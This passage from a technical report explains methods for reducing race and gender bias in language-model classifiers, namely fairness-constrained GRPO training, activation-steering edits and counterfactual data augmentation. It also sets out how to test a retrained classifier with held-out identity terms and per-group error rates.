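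The researchers built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. They labelled 1,737 pairs as needing the same answer, 379 as needing different answers, and 466 as acceptable either way. They started with a small Qwen model fine-tuned on prompts that mention no people. This model treated groups much alike but was not very helpful. Training it with ordinary GRPO on the same-answer pairs made it more helpful and more biased. On the yes-or-no decisions of DiscrimEval, the GRPO model ended with a larger gap between groups than models trained with any of the four alternative methods. All four methods slowed the growth of bias with little loss of helpfulness, but none stopped it. Transformed reward expectation matching did best on free-text answers, as scored by three other language models.

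Response matching did well on forced choices but poorly on free text. When asked about the role of a "female change management executive", the model trained this way described someone who brings a gender perspective into every initiative. Its description of the male executive included nothing equivalent. This failure would affect an employer who reads the model's reasons more than one who asks only for "yes" or "no".

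In a second experiment, whose result matters more for classifiers, Demir and colleagues trained on a mixture of prompts and applied the penalty only to pairs that needed the same answer. This is closer to how a developer would train a real model. Free-text answers still improved, but the DiscrimEval gap grew as large as it did under ordinary GRPO. When the right answer did depend on the group, the model trained with transformed matching also answered fewer questions correctly than the GRPO model. So far, there is little evidence that realistic training with these objectives would make a language model a fairer classifier.

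### Editing a model's representations while it runs

A developer can also edit the model's internal representations each time it processes a text, without retraining the model. Karvonen and Marks did this with four open models that had favoured Black and female applicants when the prompt included realistic details about the employer.

1. Run the model on the prompts from DiscrimEval, and average its representations separately for each group.
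2. Take the difference between two groups' averages, rescale it and reduce it to length 1. This gives a direction $u$ for race and another for gender.
3. Find the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along each direction.
4. When the model reads a CV, move every representation $v$ to that midpoint, at every layer and every word: $v' = v - (u \cdot v - b)\,u$.

Every text then has the same value along that direction, so the direction no longer carries any information about the applicant's group.

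In these tests, the edit reduced differences in interview rates from as much as 11 percentage points to less than 2.5, and usually to less than 1. The directions came from invented scenarios and the tests used real CVs, so the result does not depend on reusing the same texts. Directions found without any college affiliations also removed most of the bias that those affiliations caused, which suggests that the directions capture something broader than particular names.

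The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. Gemma-3 12B's average acceptance rate in the realistic setting also rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups moves the average by at most six points if both groups end up between their original rates. The edit probably made this model more lenient towards everyone, and an employer would have to adjust the cut-off.

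Editing removed dialect bias less completely. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, it reduced bias more than light retraining did in all six models. By one measure, editing lowered the preference for standard English by 7% to 21%, while retraining lowered it by 3% to 10%. Even so, the edited models continued African American English text in the same dialect only 50% to 66% of the time.

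The method can also increase the effect of a protected attribute. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* applied a similar edit to a model that predicts from tables of medical and criminal records, not from text. The effect of race fell in seven of eight settings but rose in the other, and accuracy dropped by up to 5.5 percentage points.

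### Testing the retrained classifier

The developer should hold out some identity terms from retraining and measure the gap on them afterwards. The training should be repeated with several random splits, because the gap depends heavily on the word list. The developer can then compare the percentage by which the gap falls on trained and held-out terms. A harder test holds out a whole category, such as every religious term, to see whether training on race and gender helps with religion.

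The retest should also signal the attribute in a way that the retraining did not. If the developer swapped names for retraining, the new test pairs could vary a college affiliation, an explicit statement of the attribute, or the dialect, with results reported separately for each.

Developers need to check error rates separately for each group, because overall performance can improve while the classifier mislabels more of one group's harmless texts. Some developers train on edited texts in which a small change reverses the correct label, such as replacing "Females" with "AI" in "Females should not commentate on sport". Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, found that this improves classifiers' performance on data from new sources. It raised a BERT sexism classifier's average F1 on such data from 0.56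 to 0.66.

But an edit like this also trains the classifier to treat the word "Females" as the sign of a sexist sentence. In a follow-up, *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) looked only at posts containing gendered words. F1 again improved, from 0.57 to 0.65, but the classifier labelled 37% of harmless posts sexist, up from 16%. Those posts could include women's own accounts of sexism. The Carleton classifier made the opposite error, missing toxic comments, so the developer needs both the false positive rate and the false negative rate for every group.

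Finally, the developer should retest with pairs that people agree deserve different predictions and count how often the classifier still ranks the two texts correctly. For example, "That's so gay" should get a clearly higher toxicity score than "That's so straight". The classifier that Garg and colleagues trained with $\lambda = 5$ would probably fail on most such pairs, because swapping a listed term in a toxic comment changed its score by only 0.004 on average.
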